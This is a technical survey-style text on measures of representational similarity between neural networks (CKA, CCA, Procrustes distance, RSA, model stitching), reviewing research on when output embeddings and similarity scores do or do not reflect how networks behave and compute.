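A harder test is to match images with captions using only the geometry of the two representations, without any example pairs. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried this in 2026 by searching for a rotation that aligns one representation with the other. On COCO, according to Shi and colleagues, this method ranked an average of 15% of the candidates ahead of the correct match. For CLIP, a model trained on paired images and captions, the figure was 0.06%. The shared geometry is therefore good enough to do better than guessing but far too coarse for search. In a collection of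 10,000 candidates, it would put 1,500 wrong answers ahead of the right one, compared with 6 for CLIP.

Debiased CKA, the measure that Gröger and colleagues found least convincing as evidence of convergence, predicted the success of this method better than neighbour overlap with k = 10 or the triplet and quadruplet scores did. This makes sense, because a single rotation of the whole representation depends on its overall geometry.

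Two representations may share structure even when this method fails to align them. Schnaus and colleagues also ran one speech model on recordings of two people reading the same sentences. Comparing the unaltered representations directly matched every sentence correctly, but the alignment method ranked 26.5% of the candidates ahead of the right one.

A low CKA between two models does not rule out connecting them when example pairs are available. Systems such as LLaVA connect a vision model to a language model through a small trained layer. If that layer is linear, it can undo any invertible linear transformation of the vision model's activations, including ones that lower CKA. Some researchers nevertheless use CKA to choose which vision model to connect. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this practice by applying increasingly strong transformations to the activations before training the connecting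 layer, then checking whether the finished system gets worse.

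## Output embeddings as a stand-in for internal representations

Many comparisons between models use only the last layer. Sometimes researchers have no choice, because a closed model offers only an output embedding. With open models, the reason is usually convenience, since one vector per input takes little storage and nobody has to choose among hundreds of layer pairs. Convention matters too. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) note in *Layer by Layer* that most applications of language models assume the final layer has the most useful representations.

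The CKA between two models' output embeddings can be misleading about whether the models work similarly inside. Inferring similarity from a high score and difference from a low one would be sound if models with the same behaviour had similar embeddings, models with similar embeddings had similar earlier layers, and the score gave each feature about as much weight as it has in the network's computation. Each of these conditions can fail, even in networks that do their task perfectly.

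### Different embeddings behind the same outputs

In its last layer, a language model or image classifier multiplies the output embedding h(x) of an input x by a readout matrix W. The result, Wh(x), contains one score, or logit, for each possible token or class, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Replacing h by Vh and W by WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output unchanged, as in Raghu and colleagues' argument for CCA.

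CKA changes unless V only rotates, reflects or rescales the embedding as a whole. Suppose the embedding has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance and V stretches one of them a hundredfold. CKA between the old and new embeddings is then 0.10, even though the two models give the same answers to every input. CCA is unaffected by V, so it gives a perfect score.

Models built to produce embeddings have less of this freedom. A search service compares its vectors by their dot products or angles, with no readout matrix to undo V, so stretching one direction would change the search results. CKA between two such models' embeddings therefore compares part of their behaviour, but it does not show how their earlier layers produce it.

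For models with a readout, V depends on how training went. In the linear autoencoder that Shi and colleagues studied, let E be the compressing matrix and W the reconstructing one. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never changes the matrix

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW.

To see why, write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product WE. E changes at the rate −WᵀG and W at the rate −GEᵀ. Therefore EEᵀ and WᵀW both change at the rate −(WᵀGEᵀ + EGᵀW), so their difference keeps its initial value.

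The initial weights thus determine how far V stretches each direction. For every eigenvalue λ of C, V multiplies squared lengths along one direction by

ω = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2,

compared with a balanced solution, in which C is zero. Eigenvalues of 3 and −3 give factors of 3.30 and 0.30, an elevenfold difference that has nothing to do with the data. More training data can't remove it.

Weight decay does remove it, because it penalizes the squared entries of E and W. That penalty is proportional to ω + 1/ω, which is smallest at ω = 1, so every run ends close to the balanced solution. In the experiments, the largest eigenvalue of EEᵀ was typically 4.66 times the smallest under gradient descent with small steps, compared with a predicted 4.67. With weight decay, the ratio was 1.03.

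The balanced solution is also more robust. When E and W are single numbers, small random errors in them change the output least at ω = 1. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze two-layer linear networks more generally and find that these networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and the reverse. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task.

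Practical training doesn't follow gradient flow. In the image networks of Shi and colleagues, momentum (a common way to speed up gradient descent) unbalanced the readout and the layer before it, even when they started balanced. This made the distances in two runs differ more, and weight decay removed the effect. A low CKA between the output embeddings of two language models could therefore reflect optimizer settings, which outsiders usually don't know for closed models. Regression or CCA avoids this problem if there are many more inputs than dimensions.

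### When the outputs are only close

If two models give exactly the same probabilities, their embeddings can differ only by a matrix V, provided that the model has enough labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, start from this known result. Let g(y) be the row of W that belongs to label y, and choose any label y₀ as a reference. Then

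log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = h(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)),

because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels. The left side is the same for both models. With M embedding dimensions, M labels besides y₀ give M such equations. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, the equations determine h(x) as a linear function of the other model's embedding.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer embedding dimensions, so it can easily meet this condition. An image network with ten classes and 512 neurons before its readout can't meet it, because some directions of its embedding have no effect on the output. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in any way along those directions.

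Separately trained models never have identical outputs, but their outputs can be close. Machine learning researchers usually measure this closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability in the first model. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar embeddings.

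The construction gives all readout vectors the same length and different directions. Each input's embedding is closest in direction to the readout vector of its most likely label. The second model has the same layout but with the labels in a different order, and each cluster of embeddings moves with its label. Both models still assign every input the same most likely label, but they rank the other labels differently. As the readout vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the most likely label, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero while the embeddings do not change.

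| Length of readout vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation would be 1 if an invertible linear map connected the embeddings. V therefore can't explain the difference, and replacing CKA with CCA doesn't help. Two models can thus fit their training labels almost perfectly and still have unrelated embeddings.

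Ordinary training can also produce networks with similar loss but dissimilar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings, in which the ten classes form clusters. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one run, and between the automobile and horse clusters in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

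This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which isn't small given that the divergence from any ten-class model to one that guesses uniformly is at most 2.3. The experiment shows that equally good models can have different embeddings, but it doesn't show that models with nearly the same probabilities do. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which is unusually few for ten classes.

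A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations, because unlikely labels barely affect it. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts all labels equally. For each label, it rescales both models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies over the inputs. It does the same for each input over the labels, and takes the largest value. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, compare the scaling factors. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

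The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of a small language model. The pair of CIFAR-10 runs had a distance of about 1.55, which is above both. Checking the bound also requires probabilities for all labels but one, so it can't be done with a service that returns only the few most likely tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the link between outputs and embeddings holds even where the bound does not apply. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks 16 to 256 neurons wide on an artificial task with four or six classes and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations, and both varied less from run to run. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related guarantee for models whose logits are close. In its experiments,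 small models trained to match a larger model's logits preserved that model's representational structure better than those trained with KL divergence.

Both guarantees allow for a linear map between the embeddings. Two models can satisfy them perfectly and still have a low CKA because of V.

### What the last layer leaves open about earlier ones

Two networks can also compute identical last layers in different ways. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives two ways to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. One network could have hidden neurons for "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1", and output 1 if both are active. Another could have hidden neurons for "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", and output 1 if either is active.

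Over the four possible inputs, CKA is 1 between the outputs and 0.2 between the hidden layers. The first network's hidden layer doesn't distinguish 01 from 10, and the second's doesn't distinguish 00 from 11, so no function, linear or not, could turn one hidden layer into the other.

In trained language models, the middle layers often produce more useful embeddings than the last layer. Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from each layer of several models on 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

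Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized in the training objective, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. They also link the strength of the middle layers to compression. In Pythia, a text's token vectors spread over far fewer directions halfway through the model than near either end. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced a similar drop in LLaMA3 8B largely to the first token's huge vector.

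In four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested, by contrast, a probe for image classes became steadily more accurate up to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, accuracy peaked in the middle. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, so the training objective seems to affect where accuracy peaks more than the type of data does. The results for language models may therefore not apply to commercial embedding models, whose makers usually train the last layer specifically for search.

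Many language models also match brain recordings best at intermediate layers, according to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025). In one study it covers, Aw and Toneva tested four models that encode one text and then generate another, and none matched best at the final layer. In another study, of multilingual models, the correlation between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declined, which suggests that the last layers return to language-specific features.

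A comparison of last layers can therefore understate how similar two language models are in the middle. The models for database tables described earlier fit this pattern, since the least similar pair differed mainly in the later layers. Comparing last layers can also overstate similarity, because two classifiers trained on the same labels must both separate the same classes at the end, even if their earlier layers differ. The vision models in Shi and colleagues' tests shared more neighbours with language models at their last layer than at their middle layers. No standard correction can turn a last-layer score into an estimate for the rest of the network.

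### Recurrent networks: similar dynamics, dissimilar geometry

A recurrent network updates a single activation vector, its state, as it reads each element of a sequence. The output is a linear readout of that state. A researcher who records the state has the whole representation but doesn't know the rule the network uses to update it.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, examined that rule in 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 random starts. The tasks were to remember the latest value of each of three binary signals, to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

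Although the networks had learned the same tasks, SVCCA grouped them by architecture and nonlinear function, and CKA gave similar groups. The choice of nonlinear function could even affect similarity scores more than training did. In the task with two noisy signals, a trained network that used the tanh function had higher SVCCA similarity to untrained networks than to a trained network that used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

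The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network stays in while its input is constant. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits. It also had unstable fixed points, from which the state moves toward a stable one. For each network, the researchers started the state near every fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting graphs of transitions between fixed points were very similar across architectures and nonlinear functions.

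The fixed points in the sine-wave task didn't vary systematically with the network's design either. In the task with two signals, all architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points. But the fixed points still differed by nonlinear function, and some architectures used more directions than others to add.

Some of this agreement arises because the graphs leave out distances, so they show more similarity than a measure that includes them. The researchers also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10% of the networks in the memory task). But a network that stored the three bits in a fundamentally different way would have had a different graph. At least in the memory task, low similarity between two networks mostly reflected differences in their design rather than in how they solved the task.

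### Features that take up more variance than their role suggests

CKA weights features by variance, so its results depend on what determines a feature's variance. The 2024 paper by Lampinen and colleagues contains the full version of the earlier experiment, in which a network represented an easy feature far more strongly than a hard one, although it computed both correctly. The network had four layers and received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The researchers measured variance in the layer just before the outputs, which is where output embeddings come from.

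The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Learning the hard feature therefore made the easy one more dominant.

Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a hard feature. As with XOR, a network may represent intermediate steps instead of the feature itself. To include those steps, the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant inputs. Counting this variance still left a large gap, but counting it in a network trained on the hard feature first closed the gap completely.

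Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of the gap arises because a binary feature has a variance of 0.25 if it is present half the time and 0.09 if it is present a tenth of the time. Even if the network separated "present" from "absent" by the same distance for both features, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

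Transformers had further biases. When they output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance. With sentences from an English-like grammar, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values.

The bias toward easy features isn't universal. Convolutional networks without residual connections favored color, the easiest feature of the objects they classified, but ResNets favored shape, the slowest to learn. In the experiments on binary inputs, combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) eventually produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. We can't predict which features will dominate a model's embeddings without knowing how it was trained.

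A low-variance feature can matter just as much to the output as a high-variance one. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by taking the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then adding or subtracting multiples of it. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one. In another test, they kept only the two largest principal components of the activations. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

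Under RSA, two networks that both computed hard features were less similar to each other than to a network that was trained only on several easy features and couldn't do their tasks. Lampinen and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that such results call into question a common practice in neuroscience, which is to treat the similarity between two people's brains as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. The similarity between two training runs is likewise a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

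They concede that calling this a bias is debatable, because easy and hard features do require different computations. RSA and CKA correctly show what dominates the activations, but not which features the network uses.

### When hard tasks force networks to align

*Contravariance Theory* makes the best case for inferring a network's internal representations from its outputs. It formalizes Cao and Yamins's 2024 idea that the harder a task is for networks of a given size, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions must be.

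In this theory, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one into the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from scale. The first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. If the earlier layer has d neurons and the task can't be solved with fewer than m useful ones, then at least m/d of that layer's neurons have an exact match in the other network. For a task that needs 300 of 400 neurons, that is at least 75%.

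The proof for ReLU networks relies on the kink in each neuron's response at the boundary where its input becomes positive and its output stops being zero. If the next layer uses the neuron, the kink also appears in that layer's response. A linear map can't remove the kink or move it to other inputs. The next layers of the two networks can therefore be weakly aligned only if they have kinks at the same boundaries, which requires matching neurons in the layer before.

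The second main result, called zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. If both networks are also minimal (no neuron is redundant), alignment spreads backward one layer at a time, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

Nielsen and colleagues start from the result that if two models have enough labels and assign them exactly the same probabilities, their output embeddings differ only by a linear map. If the models are also minimal, zippering extends this match to their earlier layers. In this ideal case, the outputs determine the network's internal representations, up to the differences that weak and strong alignment allow.

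Real networks are some way from it. Many are far from minimal: some large ResNets could lose whole groups of layers with little effect on accuracy. Small errors at the last layer can also grow on the way back. The theory bounds the share of neurons in layer r that match with accuracy θ by

share ≥ 1 − e² · ΠL² / ((1 − θ)² · d),

where e is the error at the last layer, d is the width of layer r, and ΠL² multiplies one squared constant for each layer in between. Suppose that each constant is 2, there are ten layers in between and d is 1,000. To guarantee that 90% of neurons match with an accuracy of 0.9, e would have to be below about 0.001. And as the KL result shows, similar predictions don't guarantee even a roughly linear match at the last layer.

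The theory has some empirical support. Thobani and colleagues compared image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A linear map related corresponding layers well just before each nonlinear function and much less well just after it. The theory predicts this pattern if the networks use their nonlinear neurons. In transformers, it predicts matching neurons inside the feed-forward sublayers and matching attention heads, but only weak alignment in the residual stream.

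Even where the theory applies fully, raw CKA can miss the alignment. *Contravariance Theory* proves this with the example of duplicated neurons mentioned at the start. Take two neurons whose responses are uncorrelated and equally strong, with Gram matrices q₁ and q₂ of length 1. Network A has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and network B has one copy of the first and M of the second. With the outgoing weights divided among the copies, both networks compute the same function, and a linear map connects their layers. Their Gram matrices are Mq₁ + q₂ and q₁ + Mq₂, which gives

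CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

This is 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100, and tends to zero as M grows. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such uneven numbers of copies. In the image networks of Li, Yosinski and colleagues, one feature had four neurons in one network and three in the other. If a second feature had three neurons in the first network and four in the second, CKA between the two layers would still be 0.96.

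The paper also corrects CKA by removing redundant neurons, scaling the remaining ones to the same size, and calculating CKA from those. This corrected CKA is 1 whenever the first theorem's conditions for a full match hold. But it requires access to the individual neurons and a way to tell which are redundant, so someone who has only the output embeddings can't use it.

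## Tests of similarity scores against behaviour

Researchers can test a similarity measure on pairs of networks whose differences they already know. They calculate a score for each pair and check whether pairs that differ more also score lower. The hard part is deciding what counts as a known difference. The layer-matching test used a layer's position in the network, but conclusions about what networks do require pairs that differ in behaviour.

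### Comparing distances with accuracy

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a similarity measure to respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). It compares linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three versions of CCA. The best of the CCA versions was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the representation.

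One study compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so changing the seed affected the distance more than large changes in depth did. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between the two and could distinguish only layers four or five apart.

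CKA did worse on sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from one BERT layer, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two training runs. To see how much information was gone by then, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative movie reviews. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

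| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 components, so CKA raised no alarm until only about 23 were left.

The formulas help explain this order. When a representation loses some components, its linear CKA with the original is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains. The cosine used to compute Procrustes distance is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ that remains. The mean squared correlation of CCA, which is closely related to PWCCA, is the share of components that remain, however small the deleted ones were.

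Both tests rest on intuitions about which changes should matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as the layer, the random seed or the number of deleted components.
2. Measure how well each one performs at something, for example with a probe.
3. Choose the best performer as the reference.
4. For every other representation, calculate its distance from the reference and the gap in performance.
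5. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The table gives the rank correlations. Even a good measure's correlations should be well below 1, because the measure has to respond to every important difference and each outcome captures only one.

| What varies | Outcome | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer, seed | Probe, matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
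| BERT: layer, seed | Probe, movie reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: deleted components, seed | Probe, movie reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
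| ResNet-14: layer, seed | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: layer, seed | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on corrupted photos | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

(PWCCA has no values for ResNet-14 because its layers had more neurons than there were inputs.)

The fourth row comes from 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, which other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that shared their words but not their meaning. All three measures partly tracked these differences, although Ding and colleagues calculated them only on ordinary sentences. This result also weakens their first test, where the distance PWCCA found between random seeds counted against it, because some of that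 distance reflected real differences in behaviour.

No measure was much use on corrupted photos or when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy varied less in these sets than on the misleading sentence pairs, or because two sources of random variation are harder to account for together. They published the sets as a challenge for future measures.

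Procrustes distance was usually close to the best measure, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for new ones. But its overall lead was small. Its average correlation for language was 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and it was level with CKA for images. The main evidence for Procrustes comes from the tests with deleted components and misleading sentence pairs.

### A larger benchmark without a winner

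Ding and colleagues tested few measures on few kinds of networks. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The benchmark has six tests. Two compare similarity scores with differences in what the models predict:

- Accuracy difference: do models with similar accuracy score higher?
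- Output difference: do models that give similar predictions for individual inputs score higher?

The other four use models that the researchers deliberately made different, or layers at known distances:

- Label randomization: does the measure separate models trained on true labels from models that memorized partly or fully random ones?
- Shortcuts: does it separate models by how far they rely on an artificial feature that gives away the label?
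- Augmentation: does it separate models by how heavily their training data was altered?
- Layer order: do layers score lower the farther apart they are?

No measure ranked first for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best for image models. It is closely related to neighbour overlap, and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA were unremarkable.

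Even one measure on one model can succeed at some tests and fail at others. These are results for BERT on movie reviews and ResNet-18 on a 100-class part of ImageNet:

| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet | Procrustes, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet | Jaccard, BERT | Jaccard, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
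| Label randomization | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

(The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others show how well the scores separate pairs from the same group from pairs in different groups, and 1 is perfect.)

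CKA ordered BERT's layers almost perfectly but was poor at identifying which copies of BERT relied on the shortcut. On ResNet-18, it separated the shortcut groups without error. So a measure's success on one architecture, or on an easy test such as layer order, is weak evidence that it will detect a hidden difference elsewhere.

Preprocessing also affected the results. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both activation matrices to the same overall size. For BERT with randomized labels, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without it, so the size of the activations seems to contain information about memorization. For one graph network, its correlation with differences in output was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

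Klabunde and colleagues note that they couldn't fully control what their models learned. Two models that differ in their predictions may also have the same representation but different classifiers on top of it, and a measure would then be penalised for correctly rating the representations as similar. All tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer, so the rankings may not hold for earlier layers. The two prediction tests also compare just ten models per dataset and architecture, which gives 45 pairs that are not independent.

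### Picking out the right architecture

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings, and some treat the best-scoring network's design as a clue to how the brain works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) first showed that this is difficult because networks with very different designs got nearly the same regression scores on recordings from macaques. In three of four visual areas, the standard deviation between networks was below 0.03.

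These networks may all resemble the brain equally well, or the scores may fail to distinguish between them. To test this, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 of its neurons per layer on 3,200 images of synthetic objects and compared them with six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent one, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. One candidate always had the right architecture, usually with different starting weights. The recordings contained no noise, so conditions were much better than in a real experiment.

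Linear regression gave the highest score to the right architecture for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, it gave a higher score to the recurrent network CORnet-S, which would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the system contained feedback connections. CKA gave the highest score to the right architecture in every case tested, although some wrong candidates came close. The margin was larger with all the neurons than with 3,000.

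They then tested whether CKA could show if the unknown system uses convolution or attention, which is closer to what neuroscientists want to know. This time, none of the 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers had exactly the same design as the target. CKA scores varied so much within each family that the families often overlapped. For seven layers of a ResNet34 and seven of a large vision transformer, the two families' scores did not differ significantly. CKA can therefore identify a network when its exact design is among the candidates, but it is much less reliable for identifying the general principle behind the design.

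The choice of images also made a difference. Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score favours the right architecture with

(right score − average wrong score) / (right score + average wrong score).

This index was higher for photos and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, and the paper recommends using natural images. Part of the gap may come from sample size, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other kind. Using fewer images raises the chance baseline of standard CKA, which makes right and wrong candidates look more alike. If both participation ratios were 50, the baseline would be 0.37 with 135 images and 0.02 with 3,000.

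### Confounds in the stimuli

Badly chosen stimuli can also produce high scores between systems that use completely different features. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that recognizes objects by shape and another that recognizes them by shininess. A balloon and a light bulb are similar in both shape and shininess, and a dog differs from them in both. The two systems therefore have nearly the same table of dissimilarities for these objects, so their RSA score is high.

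To create this situation in real networks, the researchers trained an image network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added a single colored pixel to every photo, at a position set by the photo's class. They chose the positions so that classes far apart in the normal network also had pixels far apart in the picture. A second network trained on these photos classified them perfectly but was near chance when the pixel was missing, so it had learned to use only the pixel.

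On photos with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel positions had no relation to the normal network's geometry, and it was also low on photos without the pixel. The high score therefore depended on the match between two unrelated sets of distances.

The same method worked with brain recordings. Networks that relied only on a small patch matched those from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late visual area, as well as a network trained on natural photos did. For human recordings, the researchers chose the positions using the ordinary hierarchy of categories rather than the brain data. They placed the pixels for animate things nearer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces nearer to one another than to those for bodies. With these positions,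 the network's RSA score equalled that of a normally trained network.

The hierarchy result is more worrying because real image datasets have the same structure. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, color, texture and other features, so systems that use different cues may still arrange the categories similarly. But Dujmović and colleagues deliberately added the confounds, and they acknowledge that their results don't show that such confounds caused any published result.

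They recommend varying the stimuli, running controlled experiments that separate the possible cues, and combining RSA with other methods, including CKA. Adding CKA wouldn't help much here, because it too depends only on the distances between inputs. In the pixel experiment, removing the pixel and testing the network again revealed the difference.

### What CKA says about linear readouts

Despite these failures, geometry and behaviour are mathematically connected. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures the average similarity, across all possible tasks, between the outputs of linear decoders trained on each network.

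Let z be a target, a list of M numbers that a decoder should reproduce from the activations for M inputs. For centered activations X, choose the weights w that maximize

zᵀXw / M − (b/2) · ‖w‖².

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalizes large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz / (Mb), so the decoder's output is Kz / (Mb), where K = XXᵀ is the Gram matrix. The second network's decoder outputs Lz / (Mb) in the same way. The dot product of the two outputs measures how well they agree:

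zᵀKLz / (Mb)².

For random targets z whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of zᵀKLz is tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the square roots of the corresponding averages for each network with itself gives exactly linear CKA, and b cancels.

This decoding result also explains why CKA favours large components. If the target is the pattern of component i, the output is that pattern multiplied by λᵢ/b, so features with larger variance produce stronger outputs. Harvey and colleagues get CCA by penalizing the size of the output rather than the weights. Every component that a network contains then produces output at full strength, regardless of its variance.

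The result depends heavily on averaging over tasks. CKA barely changes when a layer loses a low-variance feature that is uncorrelated with the others. But if that feature is the target, the damaged layer's decoder outputs nothing, so agreement on that task is zero. The random targets are also unlike real tasks, since two nearly identical photos can get unrelated target values.

Harvey and colleagues mention the best and worst cases over all targets as alternatives to the average. The worst case is uninformative as it stands, because a target that is the same for every input gives zero agreement between any two centered representations. Their other suggestion, to choose targets that matter for the networks being compared, seems more useful.

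They also show that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the decoders' outputs, if both measures normalize the activations the same way. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. This agrees with what Cloos and colleagues found when they optimized both scores at once.

The theory covers linear regression, not classifiers or nonlinear decoders. It also concerns what a decoder could read from a representation, and the network may not use all of that information. The experiments on easy and hard features showed that a feature's variance is a poor guide to its role in the computation.

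### Model stitching

A more direct way to find out whether one network can use another's representation is to connect them. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into an alternative to CKA. It works as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, and freeze their weights.
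2. Keep the sender's layers up to a chosen point and the receiver's layers after a chosen point.
3. Put a small trainable layer between them, usually a linear one. In convolutional networks it re-mixes the channels (the outputs of the different filters) in the same way at every position of the image.
4. Train only this layer to make the combined network do the task.
5. Measure the combined network's error on new data and subtract the error of the intact receiver. The result is the stitching penalty.

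A penalty near zero means the receiver performs about as well with the sender's representation as with its own. The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, especially in late layers. Retraining all the receiver's layers could produce a low penalty even with an untrained sender.

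Swapping early layers between networks with the same design but different starting weights raised error by at most 3%, even when the CKA between them was close to 0. Between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, the increase was at most 5%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Replacing a network's early layers with those of a network trained on more data improved its performance. CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two such networks differ but not which has the more useful representation.

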